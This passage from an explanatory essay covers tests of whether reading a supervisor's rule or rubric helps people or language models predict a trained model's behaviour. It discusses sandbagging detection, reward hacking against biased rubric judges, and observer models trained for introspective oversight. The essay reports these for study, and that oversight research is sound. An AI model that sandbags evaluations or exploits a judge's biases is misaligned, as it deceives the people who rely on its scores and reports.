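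It is also too small to mean anything. Both predictors saw the same messages, so the comparison depends only on those where exactly one of them was right. Say the predictor with samples alone was uniquely right on 55 messages and the predictor with both was uniquely right on 60. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(55 + 60 − 5²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011,

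or about 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −1.6 to 2.6 points, so the rule might have helped a little, done nothing or done slight harm. If the predictors kept differing at this rate, she would need about 18,000 messages to have even odds of detecting a true gain of 0.5. The 8-point gain is much safer. Even if those two predictors differed on as many messages as their accuracies allow, the standard error would be only 2.3 points.

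The closest published experiment is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, although they gave predictors a model's explanation of its own answer, not a description of its supervisor. Eighteen language models answered two-way questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five language models then predicted what each would answer about a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. To compare models that differ in how predictable they are to begin with, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

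(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The engineer's 8 points would be 27% of the gap to perfect accuracy, and her 0.5 points would be 2.5%. In the experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the gap. No predictor can close the whole gap if the model answers the same question differently on different tries. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have closed 77.8% of the gap, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

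### Which inputs to score

A predictor could gain the 8 points with very little insight. If the network agrees with the rule on 780 of the 1,000 messages, anyone who applies the rule by hand scores 78% and gets the other 220 wrong. The engineer most needs help with those 220, because they include the spam her rule missed and any new mistakes the network makes.

The test should therefore include many messages on which the student and supervisor disagree. It shouldn't consist only of these, since a predictor who noticed could get every answer right by reversing the supervisor's rule. If they make up half the test, copying the rule and reversing it both score 50%. The results should also include accuracy on ordinary messages, since the student and supervisor disagree less often in practice than in a balanced test.

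Inputs unlike the training data, such as messages in Portuguese, should be scored separately. Similarly, Yang and colleagues define behavior as reward hacking only if the training judge overrates the student on questions unlike those used in training.

### People as predictors

Psychologists and computer scientists already run such tests to see whether explanations help people. They call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, using one network that classified film reviews and another that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000.

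In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students first saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The improvement measures what the explanations add beyond samples of the model's behaviour, which is the stricter of the engineer's two figures. The test used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so students could not do well by working out the true label. In a second test, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input.

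Most explanations made no clear difference. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points, plus or minus 8.83. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.53 points, plus or minus 8.55. These were the only two of 20 comparisons to pass the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. No group reread the examples without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement. With margins this wide, the comparisons could also easily have missed a real gain of five points.

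Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model correctly, so the ratings could not replace the test. An engineer who finds her rule enlightening should be just as wary of taking that as a sign that she can predict the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran much larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. All groups saw the same predictions for the apartments used to compare them, so only the presentation could explain a difference between groups.

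People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. A supervisor can be readable in principle but contain too much for people to take in, which is a concern for any plan to give predictors a rubric with 16 criteria.

Seeing the formula also made large mistakes harder to catch. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see that figure stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout nearly eliminated the difference, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. These participants saw the formula of the model itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of a transparent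 supervisor. Still, the two-feature formula helped people predict the model's prices for ordinary apartments, while seeing a formula made them worse at correcting its price for the unusual one, which is another reason to score unusual inputs separately.

### Language models as predictors

Testing thousands of inputs with people is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as predictors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these predictors often solve the task themselves and barely use the explanation.

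The model under study had misclassified half of the test inputs, so always giving the true answer would score about 50%. Yet predictors that saw only the task and the category names, and none of the model's behaviour, scored above 70% on several datasets. This means they predicted the model's wrong answer on at least 40% of its errors. Adding explanations improved their scores only slightly. The predictors were fairly small (at most 15 billion parameters) and did not write out their reasoning, so stronger ones might make better use of the explanations.

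Poché and colleagues also tried hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_1", to force the predictors to rely on the explanations. The explanation that scored highest then only revealed which category each label stood for. The engineer's rule could give a similar false benefit. A predictor who reads "wire transfer" and "you have won" in it will realise that the task is to detect spam, so every group needs to know the task from the start.

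*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models, but the size of the benefit depended on who was predicting and how the researchers had edited the inputs. A gain measured with only one predictor and one test is therefore hard to interpret.

### Tests of reasons and mechanisms

Correct forecasts don't show whether the network relies on the same phrases as the rule, so the engineer can test this by changing an input and comparing how the two respond. For example, she deletes "act now" from a message that contains none of her other phrases. This switches her rule from "spam" to "not spam", and she measures how far the network's log-odds move. Repeating this over many deletions gives the attribution fidelity between rule and network. Predictors can also forecast which deletion will change the network's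 answer, with and without seeing the rule.

For the edited inputs, Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They argue that inserting random words produces unnatural inputs and that very large changes mainly test whether the predictor shares the model's knowledge of the world.

To test the mechanism, the engineer could run the student on a message with "act now" and on the same message without it, then copy one layer's internal states from the first run into the second. If the spam probability jumps, that layer carries information about the phrase that affects the answer. The engineer can compare how well predictors who know the rule and predictors who don't forecast which phrases and layers will have this effect. The Clock and Pizza networks suggest that knowing the rule will help more with the phrases than with the layers.

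*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a research plan from the AI research organisation Transluce, proposes writing such questions as short programs that can change a model's prompt, weights or internal states. Running the program gives the answer. One example looks for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The program gives a model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, has a second model rate the replies from 0 to 10, and reports sandbagging if the average falls by more than 1.5 points. The engineer would have to check that her program measures what she thinks it does, because a second model that marks down cautious replies could produce the same fall without any sandbagging. Steinhardt's claim that training data made this way can never be wrong is therefore true only of the program's output.

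Planted traits can also test whether knowing the supervisor helps, provided the trait comes from the supervisor's signal. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a suitable environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They add known biases to the judge that applies a rubric and watch for when the student starts exploiting them. Researchers could give some investigators a description of the judge and others only the student, then compare how often each group names the right bias. They should also match how often the students show the trait, as Szablewski and colleagues did.

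### Controls

Any sensible text might produce a gain, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from other model families that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the room for improvement and the borrowed ones closed 31.7%, so only about four percentage points were specific to the model. The gaps for the other families were 1.7 to 3.0 points.

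The engineer could also give some predictors a *wrong supervisor's description*, a plausible rule of the same length that she never used. If it helps as much as the real one, the gain didn't come from knowing how her network was trained. A wrong rule can also mislead people, making the real one look better than it is, so she still needs the group that gets only the task.

She should also score the forecasts against the base model, as it was before training on her labels. A language model trained on much of the internet may already treat "you have won" as a sign of spam. If her rule predicts the base model just as well as the trained one, its match with the trained model is no evidence that anything carried over from her labels. The word-list study lacked this comparison.

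Training several networks with different random seeds would show whether the gain comes from the procedure or from chance in a single run. If five networks had gains of 4, 1, −2, 3 and −1 points, the average would be 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.1. Testing more messages would make each gain more precise, but it would not remove the real differences between the networks. The standard error in the earlier example ignores this variation because it describes only one student.

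In the remaining control, the engineer trains one student on her rule and another on labels from an unreadable network that is equally accurate. She then measures how well people predict each student when they are given its supervisor. Equally accurate labels can still differ in how easy they are to learn. The rule's errors probably follow a simpler pattern, so its student might be more predictable even to someone who never reads the rule.

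To test whether reading the supervisor's rule helps predictors forecast the student's behavior, a researcher can keep the student fixed and vary what the predictors see. One group gets the text of the rule, and another gets only the rule's label for each test message. Both groups know what the supervisor would answer, but only the first can see why. If they forecast the student equally well, reading the rule didn't help.

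A readable supervisor does allow one measurement that a sealed box wouldn't, because its text can go into the student's prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues had their students write answers with the rubric in the prompt. They then calculated how much less likely the same student was to write those answers without it:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)],

averaged per token. A gap near zero means that the student already writes much as it would with the rubric in view. In all four runs, the gap followed the stronger judges' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak training judge it stopped improving partway through training, at about the time that the stronger judges' scores did, while the training judge's own scores kept rising. A developer could use it to decide when to stop. Repeating the calculation with an unrelated rubric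 would show how much of this depends on having the right text.

### Observers trained on the student's behaviour

A large sample can be much more informative than the few examples a person has time to read. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports training Qwen3.6-27B on tens of thousands of questions about its own behaviour. The researchers added a new role, the *observer*, which uses the same weights as the assistant that talks to users and can draw on the internal computation behind the assistant's replies.

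Half of the training questions were about what the assistant would do with a prompt, and another language model wrote the answers after reading five sampled replies. The other half were about replies that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The researchers then tested the observer on new kinds of question. One test was about the assistant's reasons. A user gives an opinion on a moral dilemma, the assistant agrees, and the observer has to say whether the assistant would have answered differently without that opinion. The researchers check the observer's answer by running the assistant again without the opinion.

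The table shows the average AUROC over five such sets of tests, and accuracy on 489 multiple-choice questions about replies that the assistant had not yet written.

| Method | Judging a finished exchange (AUROC) | Predicting a reply in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 63% |
| GLM-5.3, an outside model reading the text | 0.828 | 48% |
| Activation oracle, reading internal states | 0.796 | 71% |
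| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 58% |
| Observers built from two other models | 0.684 and 0.647 | 43% |

The observers built from other models had the same training data but not the assistant's weights. The paper's detailed results give a slightly lower score for the better one, at most 0.663. The researchers take the large gap as evidence that sharing weights helps. The gap probably exaggerates the advantage, because GLM-5.3 did far better than both of these observers without any of this training, so the two models may have learned the task badly. The observer that shares the assistant's weights leads GLM-5.3 by about 0.08.

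The activation oracle was best at predicting replies in advance. It may have had an advantage, because it had trained on predicting behaviour and the questions came from the project that produced it. Still, both results suggest that access to the student's internals can be more useful than a large set of examples alone. The results come from one model, and some tests were small, with only 40 items on reward hacking.

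Training the observer also changed the assistant. When the researchers questioned the retrained assistant directly, AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They don't know whether its behaviour had become more obvious or whether it had become better at reporting on itself. A test of prediction gain should therefore use forecasts of the original student, as the figures in the table do.

The observer's questions did not describe the labels and rewards used to train Qwen3.6-27B. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a student with a known supervisor, such as a model trained on a published rubric, and include the rubric with half of the questions. If the observer predicted the student's behavior no better with the rubric than without it, reading the rubric would have added nothing the observer could not already learn from the student.
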